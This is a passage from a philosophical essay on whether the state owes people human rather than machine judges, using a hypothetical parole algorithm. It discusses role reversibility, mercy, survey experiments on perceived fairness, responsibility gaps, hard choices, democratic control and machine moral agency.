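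Some human decision-makers fail even this version. An immigration officer can't be deported from her own country, yet she decides whether other people have to leave it. Limiting the principle to fellow citizens would avoid this problem, but it would give foreigners no protection against a machine. The principle also requires that the people being judged could become judges. Panel members could become prisoners, but many American states bar people with serious convictions from juries, and a man on parole has little prospect of joining a parole board. Anyone who uses role reversibility to argue against the machine should probably want to change that too.

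Outside the courts, human decision-makers often meet the condition easily. A welfare official may lose her job and apply for benefits, and nearly every doctor eventually becomes a patient. The condition matters more for the official, because she can cut off someone's income. A doctor who gives a diagnosis isn't exercising power over the patient, so an argument about equal power gives the patient little reason to insist on a human.

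Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, challenges the basis of the argument. He has his own objections to AI judges, but he regards role reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and thinks AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. If so, democracy might require reversibility of human judges but not of machines. For example, human judges who were exempt from the law might favour their own class. A machine has no class to favour, and the state can check its rulings for bias directly.

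Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that equality matters here for its own sake. A citizen under the immune foreign judges may know that they are scrupulously fair and still object to their position over him. Anyone who finds that objection reasonable will think the parole machine has the same fault, while those who think the citizen is merely being proud will side with Ebrahimi Afrouzi.

### Mercy

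Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later gave role reversibility a different purpose. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* argues that it makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The last claim goes further than their earlier article, which allowed for robot judges once there were robot defendants. On their view, a machine could release exactly the same prisoners as a merciful panel without showing them mercy.

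Huq, like Tasioulas, thinks nobody is entitled to mercy, and he considers it a poor foundation for a right because it is discretionary. A defender could still say that the prisoner has a right to a judge who is capable of mercy, just as a job applicant may be entitled to have someone read his application but not to get the job. But a panel that is free to show mercy is also free to show it unequally, and the prisoners it passes over will have no way to complain.

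### What people say about machine judges

Philosophers may be defending something that the people being judged don't miss, which is a reason to find out what people think. In most of the research, though, participants imagine a decision about someone else instead of receiving one themselves.

Binns and colleagues gave participants fictional cases in which a computer had made a decision that went badly for someone, about a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, a seat on an overbooked flight or a frozen bank account. These cases prompted worries about indignity. Huq quotes another finding, that the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data seemed unfair to some people. But the researchers also found that thinking about automation eased some concerns about justice while raising others. The study dates from 2018, when such a system typically turned a form into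 a number. The complaint in the paper's title, about reducing a human being to a percentage, fits that software better than it fits a machine that listens to testimony.

For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held workshops at the end of 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and at applying rigid criteria, but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They worried about losing what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. Most people who want to negotiate want to affect the result, so a machine that responded well to unusual circumstances might satisfy them. Most people had not yet talked to a capable language model when the workshops took place, so participants today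 might describe machines quite differently.

### A day in robot court

Chen and colleagues tested the value of a hearing more directly, in experiments with a large American sample. In the first, each participant read about one of three decisions against a 25-year-old named John Smith. He was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during a robbery he committed.

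The stories varied in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complicated to describe in simple terms. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions. The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, participants read that the judge or the algorithm could predict the relevant risks with very high accuracy.

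Participants rated proceedings before humans as fairer. But a hearing improved the ratings of both human and machine decision-makers, so people evidently saw some point in speaking to a machine. Being able to follow the reasoning also helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that these features can partly, and perhaps entirely, close the gap when the algorithm offers them and the human doesn't. Because a hearing also improves a human judge's ratings, the experiment gives more support to replacing an official who decides from the papers than to replacing one who listens.

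The researchers also examined which beliefs might explain the gap. Beliefs about the accuracy of the outcome and the thoroughness of the process explained more of it than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him. This analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests an explanation, but it weakens the case for citing public opinion in favour of a non-instrumental defence. Participants had read that both decision-makers were highly competent, yet many seem to have still believed that the human would do the job better. Without that belief, the preference for humans might shrink a good deal. Chen and colleagues expect that the machine's better record may eventually narrow or close the gap where people can see figures on accuracy.

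Reasons appear to matter outside the courts too. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, report that giving people reasons for a public decision makes it seem fairer to them.

### A human in name only

The most recent experiments added a person who consults the machine but has the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's earlier description of the project, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human judge's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

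Adding a human eliminated the gap, even when that person's scrutiny was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found much the same. Participants rated AI judges less fair than human judges in procedure and in how they treated people, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together about as highly as human decisions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people want somebody to think carefully about each case. Participants seemed content with a judge who barely looked. Perhaps they cared who held the authority, not how much effort he made. That would fit role reversibility fairly well, since even a lazy judge is subject to the law. Or they may have assumed that any human check would catch serious mistakes. We can't tell which from the 2026 results, but they support the researchers' warning about "human-washing", where nominal oversight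 makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

The reassuring effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. This may be because people who already distrust the courts don't gain much confidence from hearing that a judge has signed something.

### How much accuracy people would give up

An experiment that describes both the human and the machine judge as highly accurate can't show whether people would accept worse decisions to have a human judge. To find out, researchers could tell participants how many prisoners a human panel and a machine each wrongly hold, then vary the numbers until participants switch their preference. They could also ask participants to imagine being the prisoner, since it is easier to accept mistakes when someone else serves the extra time.

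Woodruff and colleagues describe British citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who heard expert evidence over several days and weighed the accuracy of AI systems against how well their decisions could be explained. The juries put accuracy first in healthcare, where a patient with a suspected stroke, for example, mainly wants the right diagnosis, but not in the other situations they considered. Getting an explanation is different from being judged by a human, but the result shows that people will sometimes accept more mistakes in exchange for a better procedure, and that how many they accept depends on what is at stake.

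The city of Flint, Michigan, made a real sacrifice of this kind in 2018. According to Huq, the city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes, but gave it up under community pressure and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. This doesn't show that the residents valued human judgment for its own sake, because they may have distrusted the tool or wanted the city to inspect every neighbourhood equally.

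People don't always choose a human decision-maker when they have something at stake. In the online experiment in *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistribution, and fear of human bias didn't explain the preference. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably, though their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. People can evidently choose the machine in advance and still like its decisions less, so it is risky to infer from satisfaction scores that they prefer human judges.

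### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

Even if a survey found that nine in ten prisoners felt insulted by the parole machine, it wouldn't follow that the state had insulted them. A defendant in 1950 might have felt insulted that his judge was a woman, and he would have been wrong. People can also be disrespected without feeling it. A servant whose employers have discussed him in front of him since he was a boy may think nothing of it.

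The feeling of being heard is also easy to produce. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a computer more gently when the same computer asked for the rating, and liked computers that flattered them. A government could probably make prisoners feel heard by giving the machine a kind voice and having it repeat their main points, even if nothing they told it affected the ruling. Human panels can do this too, by nodding while a prisoner speaks when they have already agreed to refuse him.

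Attitudes still matter. People obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so a government has an instrumental reason to care how its courts appear. Attitudes can also help determine what counts as an insult. Turning your back on someone who is speaking is rude because people take it that way, and you are being rude if you know this and do it anyway. Similarly, if citizens generally take a machine's verdict to mean that the state couldn't be bothered with them, officials who know this have a reason not to use one. But that reason depends on a convention that may change.

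Huq suspects that this one will. He writes that what strikes us as dehumanizing may seem ordinary to our children, and that the present demand for human review may be little more than an aesthetic preference about how we deal with officials. He may be right about our children, but people get used to real wrongs as well as imaginary ones, so the children's comfort wouldn't prove that nothing was missing. Citizens who grew up under the immune foreign judges might be fond of them, but would still be under the power of people their law couldn't reach.

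## What people lose when they hand decisions over

The defences so far have concerned what others owe the prisoner. But if a state replaces its parole board with a machine, the board members also stop making decisions, and so, less directly, do the citizens on whose behalf they decided. Some philosophers think this would diminish them even if every ruling were right, while others think it would partly be a relief.

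### Effective responsibility

Susienka's second argument about dignity concerns the people who stop deciding. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that a democracy needs every mature person to help form the values by which people live together, both for the general welfare and for each person's full development. He thought democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and lose their "effective responsibility", the sense that what their society does is partly up to them.

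Dewey was concerned with political exclusion, but Susienka thinks machines could produce the same detachment without excluding anybody. A government might have software work out people's interests and preferences from their data and then act on them. Nobody would need to ask the citizens anything, and they might stop seeing the results as their own doing.

People who apply a law also get regular chances to doubt it. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, stating what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Software can predict how courts will apply a law, but no prediction answers that question. One of her examples is a person who refused to comply with the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery. A machine that enforced the act flawlessly would have returned everyone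 it caught, without anyone having to decide whether to return them.

Similarly, a board member who has to refuse parole to her tenth frail old man under the same statute may begin to doubt the statute, and she can complain to a legislator or resign. The machine at step three flags rules that defeat the purposes of parole, and it could count the frail old men across the whole state, which no board member could do. But it could miss a rule that serves a bad purpose well. Somebody also has to read its reports and care about them, and people who never deal with prisoners may find the reports easy to ignore.

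Keeping people involved may lead to better laws in the long run, but nobody can count on that. Susienka also gives the example of juries, which sometimes acquit a guilty defendant because they think the law is unjust, but all-white juries in the American South also acquitted men who had murdered Black people. Dewey's claim that taking part is part of a full human life doesn't depend on better results. Neither does Susienka's claim that people who come to see themselves and others as having nothing to contribute fail to treat themselves as their dignity demands. Both claims could be true in a country where machines wrote excellent laws.

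A parole board has only a few members, so most citizens would notice no change in their own lives if a machine replaced it. Susienka accepts that the damage may be less acute in a single case, but worries mainly about the general practice over time. She cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and asks how far division and mistrust explain it. Many people may also feel they have little effective responsibility left to lose. Susienka wants a public debate about where to use machines. It would be better to hold that debate early, because it depends on the habits of judgment that she expects automation to weaken.

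### Acting against one's own values

Even officials who keep their jobs may lose something if they rely on software, because they can end up acting against their own values, as Karlan argues in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*. He describes a hiring manager, Hallie, who wants to find a good candidate and treat all applicants fairly. She uses a filtering program to cut over 250 applications to 15, interviews six people and hires one who does the job well. But such programs can worsen the biases of human recruiters, so she has probably broken her own commitment to fairness without knowing it. Karlan calls a decision authentic when it follows the ideals the person sincerely accepts at the time, and by that standard Hallie's decision was inauthentic.

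Although her company got a good employee, Hallie has lost some authenticity in her decisions that a better machine would restore. Karlan notes that people reading otherwise identical CVs respond more often to those with white-sounding male names. A fair program would therefore make Hallie's decisions more authentic than her own tired reading of 250 CVs does. His argument is a good reason to avoid software whose workings nobody can check, but it is no reason to prefer people once a machine reliably applies its user's values.

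### When nobody is to blame

Responsibility can also be a burden. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does something that a person would have been responsible for doing, and nobody is fully responsible for it. Most want to prevent such gaps, but Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that we have some reason to welcome them.

Mainz and colleagues imagine a government that plans to give money to people of modest means and must choose whether officials or an AI system will decide who qualifies. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so some applicants would wrongly be denied money either way. But if an official makes the mistake, a person is also responsible for a wrong. That can lead to blame, punishment and a guilty conscience, and Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad for the official in itself. Suppose your daughter and another woman are in hospital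 after a fight that one of them started, and nobody will ever find out which. You would still hope, for your daughter's sake, that she wasn't the attacker. If that hope is reasonable, being responsible for a wrong makes a person's life go worse even when it has no further consequences.

This is a non-instrumental argument for machines because it doesn't depend on machines making better decisions. Mainz and colleagues distinguish it from an earlier argument by the philosopher John Danaher about the burden of tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and fulfilling one means failing in the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may wonder for years whether she chose rightly. Danaher thinks handing some of these choices to machines could reduce the moral and psychological burden.

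Danaher's argument applies to people with a conscience. Mainz and colleagues also want to cover people who feel no burden, such as two recruiters in their paper who reject Black applicants, one with pleasure and one out of habit. Mainz and colleagues think letting a machine take over would be better for the recruiters themselves, as well as for the applicants, if the firm can't find other people to do the work.

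A defender of human judgment can reply that officials who never decide can't do good either. Mainz and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that doing right makes a life go better, but they think avoiding wrong can matter more. They add that even if the two matter equally, officials who are wrong often enough can be better off leaving decisions to the machine. For example, if officials are right in only four cases out of ten, and each right decision adds 10 to the value of their lives while each wrong one subtracts 10, they lose 2 per decision on average.

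The same arithmetic can favour the officials. If a wrong decision is *k* times as bad for an official as a right one is good, she gains on balance when more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of her decisions are right. That threshold is 50 percent if *k* is 1, and 80 percent if *k* is 4. Nobody knows how to measure *k*, but a careful board could well be above the threshold. An honest mistake is also probably not as bad for the person who makes it as starting a fight or rejecting people for their race. The argument therefore gives bigots a stronger reason to stop deciding than it gives conscientious board members, and a state can usually dismiss bigots.

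Conscientious people might also resent being spared responsibility. A doctor who has built her life around medicine could feel insulted if a hospital replaced her with a machine so that she wouldn't be responsible for future mistakes. Mainz and colleagues respond to this charge of paternalism by saying that their argument gives only one reason among many for using machines. If a hospital adopted a machine because it was faster or more accurate, having fewer people responsible for wrongs would be an added benefit.

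Another reply is that the responsibility gap doesn't exist. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead. Other philosophers trace responsibility back to whoever chose to use the machine, just as we blame a drunk driver for a crash he was in no state to prevent, because he chose to drink. If they are right, the minister who bought the parole machine has to answer for its wrongful refusals. But this reply weakens any defense of human judgment that appeals to responsibility, because officials give up less responsibility by using the machine if they still have to answer for what it does.

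Relief for the board members is also a poor reason to give the prisoner. If an official told him that the state had chosen the machine so that nobody would be to blame for a wrongful refusal, he would probably conclude that nobody wanted to be responsible for him. A state worried about its board members could instead give them fewer cases and have several people share each decision.

### Choices with no best option

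Some decisions have no right answer for a machine to find. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang describes choices in which each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall, such as whether to become a doctor or an architect. The two careers are not equally good either, because if they were, a slightly higher salary for architects would settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. Chang says such options are on a par and calls a choice between them a hard choice.

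More information won't necessarily help, since someone can know everything relevant about both careers and still face a hard choice. Chang therefore distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty. Someone who knows too little about two options may toss a coin, but she argues that how the options compare in a hard choice never makes this permissible. In other work she holds that people settle a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason for it. A student who commits herself to medicine makes healing people matter more in her life than it otherwise would.

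According to Chang, current technology does not account for hard choices. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, finds a similar omission in one philosophical standard for keeping AI under human control. The standard requires a system to identify the relevant human reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but Kozlovski points out that the reasons may not favour any single action.

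The same is true at step three. If the purposes of parole include protecting the public, rewarding reform and completing a deserved punishment, release and refusal may be on a par for some prisoners. Even a perfect understanding of those purposes would then not settle the choice, and somebody would have to make it on some other basis.

In private life, the person whose life it is should make the commitment. If an app chose a student's career, she would lose the chance to commit herself to it, even if the app picked the career she would have chosen. Her loss is non-instrumental, and it passes the fixed-verdict test. A parole case is different because the panel would make the commitment and the prisoner would live with it. One panel might commit itself to mercy and another to punishment, so two similar men would serve different terms. It seems better for the public to make this kind of commitment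 than for either panel to do so. A legislature could decide that the state will be merciful in such cases, and a machine could then apply that decision to everyone.

Legislators can do this only for the hard choices they foresee. Chang doubts that any government could stop machines from making decisions for people, and she would rather build machines that recognize a hard choice and bring in a human. Posner similarly wants a human to flip the coin in close calls, although on Chang's account the human shouldn't be flipping a coin. A parole machine built this way would have to distinguish hard choices from cases where it merely lacked information. How many cases it would pass to people depends on how often release and refusal are on a par, which nobody has measured.

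### Knowing better and being in charge

Even when a decision has a right answer, knowing it doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop drinking, but she can't forbid him to drink. The philosopher David Estlund makes this point against epistocracy, the rule of those who know most. He thinks some political decisions are better than others, and that some people may be better at identifying which, but he denies that this alone gives those people the right to rule.

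Estlund thinks rulers need a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept. The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner explains in Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky's journal issue *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) why Estlund thinks experts can't provide one. Experts may share some hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, perhaps because most of them come from wealthy families. This suspicion may be false, but it isn't unreasonable, so experts can't justify their rule to people who hold it merely by promising better results.

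The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held a view of authority that is more favorable to machines. He thought an authority is justified when it provides a service, which is to help people follow the reasons they already have better than they would by working everything out for themselves. A walker who wants to cross tidal sands alive should obey the local guide, even when she can't see why. At step three, parole officials are in the walker's position. They already have reasons to release prisoners who have reformed and to hold those who are dangerous, and they would do both better by following the machine.

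But the prisoner, unlike the walker, will be locked in whether or not he follows anybody's advice. Raz's view is better at explaining why officials might defer to the machine than who may use force against the prisoner, which is closer to Estlund's question. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. A defender of human judgment could argue that a community's choice of what to punish, and why, is one of these matters. That argument is plausible for the aims of parole, but much less so for whether a particular man has met them.

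### Rule by algorithms

Kapelner asks whether objections like Estlund's would also work against machines. He imagines a future in which governments have gradually handed all their decisions to algorithms that nobody supervises. He assumes that these algorithms govern much better than people do, and that their makers can't control or precisely predict the results. He also assumes that the algorithms don't together form an artificial person with wishes of its own. In this future, constitutional guarantees still protect basic rights.

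Danaher argued in 2016 that government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", threatens legitimacy because algorithms are often opaque. If citizens can't find out the reasons for a decision, they may reasonably suspect that it rests on reasons they would reject. Kapelner doubts that this objection succeeds, or that Estlund's would. He thinks we demand such strong justification from rulers because a person with power over others may treat them as inferiors, subject to his private will. Algorithms have no private will, so under their rule nobody rules over anybody else. Reasonable people can also suspect that democracy produces poor results, but this doesn't make it illegitimate.

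If Kapelner is right, the argument that a judge must be able to change places with the defendant is also weaker. The foreign judges in the earlier example were people who benefited from an immunity that the citizens lacked. A machine can't go to prison either, but it doesn't benefit from its immunity, and nobody else gains a higher rank from it. Someone who still feels that the machine stands above the citizens may actually be objecting that the citizens can't influence it.

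That is close to Kapelner's own objection, which is about freedom. Suppose a scientist implants a chip in a man's brain that switches off his deliberation whenever he faces a career decision and picks an option at random. She then leaves and never learns what becomes of him. She hasn't replaced his will with hers, but he is less free, because what he wants no longer makes any difference. Kapelner thinks citizens under the algorithms would be unfree in the same way. He distinguishes this from a mere incapacity, such as being unable to breathe in outer space, because people created the algorithmic government and could change it. He concludes that no amount of efficiency or growth could compensate them for this loss of freedom, which matters apart from its consequences.

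The comparison with the chip is weaker than it looks because the man used to control his career, while a single voter has almost no influence over who governs her. Voters together can dismiss a government, and losing that power would be serious. But if they can still change the arrangement, as Kapelner says, their wishes make some difference. A public that reviewed the algorithms every four years and could switch them off would be like the citizens who could send the foreign judges home. The argument is therefore strongest against a system that people can't realistically get rid of. It is weaker against one parole machine in a working democracy, though Kapelner warns that partial automation can also reduce democratic control.

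### Delegating to a machine

Legislatures already leave many decisions, such as approving medicines and setting safety limits, to agencies run by officials whom voters don't elect. An appointed parole board is much the same. If legislators may leave parole to such a board, they could presumably leave it to a machine and answer Estlund by saying that the voters' representatives put the machine in charge.

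This is a good answer as far as the machine's formal authority goes. But legislators can summon an agency's officials, question them and have them removed, and the officials can refuse an outrageous order. With a machine, legislators would have to question the people who run it, who may not know why it denied a particular prisoner release. Statutes are also often vague. An agency told to release prisoners whenever this is "in the public interest" makes policy when it decides what that means, and so would a machine with the same instructions.

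Before delegating parole decisions to a machine, a legislature could state and rank the aims of parole, and require the machine to report every case the statute does not resolve. The public might then have more control than it has over a board whose members each apply their own idea of what parole is for. Louisiana's board members vote for release at different rates, and voters did not choose those differences.

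Several sensible delegations can still add up to a loss of control. A legislature might automate parole one year, bail the next and disability benefits after that, with good evidence each time. Legislators would then have less and less direct experience of how their laws affect people, and would depend more on the machines' own reports when deciding whether to keep using the machines.

### Forgetting how to judge

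A legislature can take a power back from a machine only if it has somebody else to give it to. Susienka notes that using AI to make decisions gives institutions less reason to hire and train people to make them. If a machine decided parole for twenty years without hearings, a state might have nobody who had ever conducted one. Its legislators could still vote to abolish the machine, but they would have nothing ready to replace it.

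People also need skill to notice when a machine goes wrong. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had that skill, but recruits who learned the job from a tool's scores might not.

Both losses matter because of their long-run consequences. They wouldn't matter if the machine could never break down, fall into the wrong hands or need replacing. The three steps of the parole example don't rule out these possibilities, because they describe only how well the machine decides while it is working. A defender of human judgment can therefore accept step three and still worry about the loss of skill.

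But this worry doesn't entitle the prisoner to a human decision. If the state sent his case to a panel to keep its members in practice, he would face a higher risk of a wrongful refusal for the sake of everyone else's security. It would be fairer to have people practise on copies of real cases, as pilots do in simulators, while the machine's rulings took effect. They might judge less seriously if nobody's freedom depended on the result, so a state might have to let some prisoners volunteer to have a panel decide their cases.

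Losing a skill can also be bad in itself. If Dewey was right that people develop by taking part in shared decisions, a community that forgot how to judge its members fairly would be worse off even if it never needed the skill again. People would keep some of the skill, because they would still have to judge one another as parents, colleagues and friends. But in those roles they seldom have to decide, as a parole board does, what they owe to a stranger who has done something terrible.

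## Whether a machine could meet these moral demands

Most defences of human judgment assume that machines lack something, such as moral agency, consciousness, vulnerability or membership in a community. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. If no machine could have these traits, progress in AI can't undermine the defences in the way it can undermine the instrumental arguments. Some of the defences might no longer hold if a machine could acquire them.

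### Moral judgment without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no engineer could remove. One is that a robot follows instructions its designers have spelled out, so it could exercise moral judgment only if somebody could write moral judgment down as a complete list of principles. Purves and colleagues think nobody can. Danaher explains in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) that they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that even under a subtle moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that moral judgment doesn't use general principles, but always responds to the details of the case.

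Anyone who tried to write a complete code for parole would have to keep adding exceptions. A rule that gave credit for completed courses would need an exception for prisons that offer hardly any. That exception would in turn need one for a man who asked to move to such a prison so that he would have less to do.

Danaher objects that designers don't have to spell everything out, because a machine learning system can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. This was partly a prediction in 2015, but current language models bear it out. Nobody wrote them a rule about guide dogs, yet they could tell that a blind man's dog didn't defeat the purpose of a ban on dogs. A model's parameters are a program of a sort, but not a list of principles that anyone could state. So even if McDowell is right about moral codes, it doesn't follow that machines can't judge.

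Purves and colleagues also think that judgment requires at least one of four abilities, rather than rules. In a passage that Susienka quotes, they list the ability to perceive facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, moral experience with a certain felt character, and wide reflective equilibrium. To reach reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Purves and colleagues think that no robot could have any of these abilities, even in principle.

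That is now much less certain. A language model can revise a principle when someone gives it a counterexample, though it may have no settled judgments to bring into equilibrium. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the values models express can change with the wording of a prompt, that their moral answers can be inconsistent across cases, and that they can argue from incompatible moral perspectives without holding any of them. A panel member who behaved like this would seem to have no moral views. But these are faults in performance that a better model might not have, and step three of the parole example assumes a better model. It is much less clear that more training could give a machine experiences.

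### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection that Purves and colleagues raise would apply even to a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a person's. They think that someone who takes a life must also do so for the right reasons. A racist might join a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, yet obey every rule of combat. A sociopath might also obey the rules, though he never treats harm to others as a reason against doing something. We would hesitate to send either man to war, even if he killed only lawful targets. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is at best like the sociopath, because it can't treat anything as a reason.

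This objection passes the fixed-verdict test. If a panel member refuses parole to a dangerous man because she dislikes his accent, she wrongs him, even though he should stay in prison.

Learning from examples does little to answer this objection. A system trained on thousands of good decisions may reproduce them only because training rewarded it for matching them. Danaher uses the term "moral conformism" for doing what morality requires without acting for moral reasons, and better training might produce only better conformism. The technician's test from the parole example can show that a ruling depended on a relevant fact, such as the prisoner's months in hiding, but it can't show that the system acted for moral reasons. A sociopathic soldier's conduct can also depend on relevant facts if he has learned which ones would get him court-martialled.

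Even if the objection is sound, it may not be decisive. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and easily confused, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20 percent of the time. He compares this soldier with a machine that can't act for moral reasons but picks such a target only 5 percent of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage of this kind could outweigh their objection.

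Real soldiers also act for bad reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to send machines that can't act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably act for the right one. A parole machine could have learned a bias against certain accents from its training data, but it couldn't refuse a man parole because it disliked him. Whether the panel is preferable in this respect depends on how often its members act for bad reasons and how much worse that is than acting for no reason.

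Purves and colleagues have a partial reply. An army that tries to keep sociopaths out will still let some in, but that is different from having a policy of sending sociopaths to war. Similarly, a state that sometimes appoints a callous board member by mistake is different from one that chooses a judge it knows can't care. A state can only give this reply if it tries to appoint good board members.

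### A life behind the judgment

Robert Sparrow's objection has more to do with who the judge is. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live for another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that predicts, with astounding accuracy, what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

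Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam foolish. We don't think people are foolish when they use an app to calculate compound interest or follow an engineer's advice about their car, because it doesn't matter who does the thinking in those cases. But a moral choice belongs to a particular person. If Adam comes to regret this one, he will feel remorse for his own decision, not the app's.

Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice on a choice about a dying parent has more force when it comes from someone who has faced the same choice. A sentiment that is profound when an admirable person expresses it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine can't give its words this force, because it hasn't lived a life that could show it understands them. Nor can it feel remorse, which requires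 a life that guilt could ruin and forgiveness could transform. Training it on ethics books wouldn't help, because the books don't contain their writers' authority.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies that someone could decide to live by a message on a tea towel while knowing nothing about who put it there. Gogoshin also changes the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam for long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide about his father and is running out of time, so he asks Hal which option best fits his own values and his father's. This Adam seems much less foolish, although he is just as responsible for what he does. Gogoshin suggests that a machine might even detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being capable of remorse.

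Sparrow is more convincing about advice than about verdicts. Adam can ignore advice, so it needs some authority of its own to move him, whereas a prisoner stays in prison whatever he thinks of the panel members' lives. Courts also try to keep the judge's biography out of the ruling. A sheltered young judge can pass the same sentence, with the same legal force, as an old one who has buried two children. But board members do more than rule. If one of them tells a prisoner to stop blaming his victim, he may listen because she has plainly had to face something shameful in her own past. The same remark from a machine might well sound like a platitude.

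Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine with a life of this kind. He suspects that if one lived among us, with a face and body expressive enough for us to recognize its remorse, we would no longer be sure it was a machine. That doubt may save the claim in his paper's title, but it doesn't help defend a human parole panel. The prisoner wouldn't care whether we called such a judge a machine, and the objection to it would no longer apply.

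### Moral agents that feel nothing

Some recent work denies that a moral agent needs feelings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency requires the ability to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and that an entity could have all four without conscious experience. For example, someone who believes that Switzerland is a country can act on that belief by packing her passport, although the belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling longing.

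If Semler is right, the comparison with the sociopath is misleading. The sociopath's fault would be that he gives no weight to harm to others, not that he feels nothing. A machine that did give weight to such harm could then act for the right reasons without feeling anything.

Véliz (2021) disagrees in *Moral zombies*, arguing that algorithms are a kind of moral zombie and not moral agents. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary creatures physically identical to people but with no inner experience. The argument is fairly persuasive about pain, since it is hard to see how anyone could fully grasp what is bad about pain without having felt any. It is less persuasive about equality or desert, which matter more in many parole cases.

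Semler thinks machine moral agents are possible but that none exist today. Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. It concludes that giving them moral decisions is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because what should be a moral action becomes mere behaviour. This defence of human judgment is non-instrumental, but it would no longer apply once somebody built a real artificial agent.

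Keshet (2026) is more sceptical in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and recognizes its actions as its own. A language model's output gets its meaning from people, much as a printed page does. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, and Keshet denies that this is choice. He is surely right about that, but a parole machine could run without randomness.

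He claims more broadly that a model only maps inputs to outputs statistically, so reasons play no part in what it does. But a neuroscientist might one day describe a board member's brain just as completely, and we wouldn't conclude that the board member had refused parole for no reason. The sceptic therefore has to show that thoughts in a brain have a meaning of their own that no trained network could acquire. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

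### Whether behaviour is enough

With a human panel, too, a prisoner can judge the members only by their behaviour. According to Semler, Mark Coeckelbergh holds that our dealings with one another already depend on how others appear to us, so the right appearance and behaviour might be enough in a machine too. On this view, a machine that listens, justifies its rulings and corrects itself does all that respect requires.

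Such a machine might be very good at correcting itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to understand when people blame it and respond properly, because it will sometimes make mistakes. If a lawyer showed the parole machine a mistake, it could reopen every affected case that day. A board member might feel terrible about the same mistake but do much less about it.

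Semler replies that appearances are good evidence among people only because we already know that other people are conscious. In one of her examples, Bert behaves exactly as if he loved Ernie but feels nothing. If Ernie found out, he would conclude that the relationship had been a sham.

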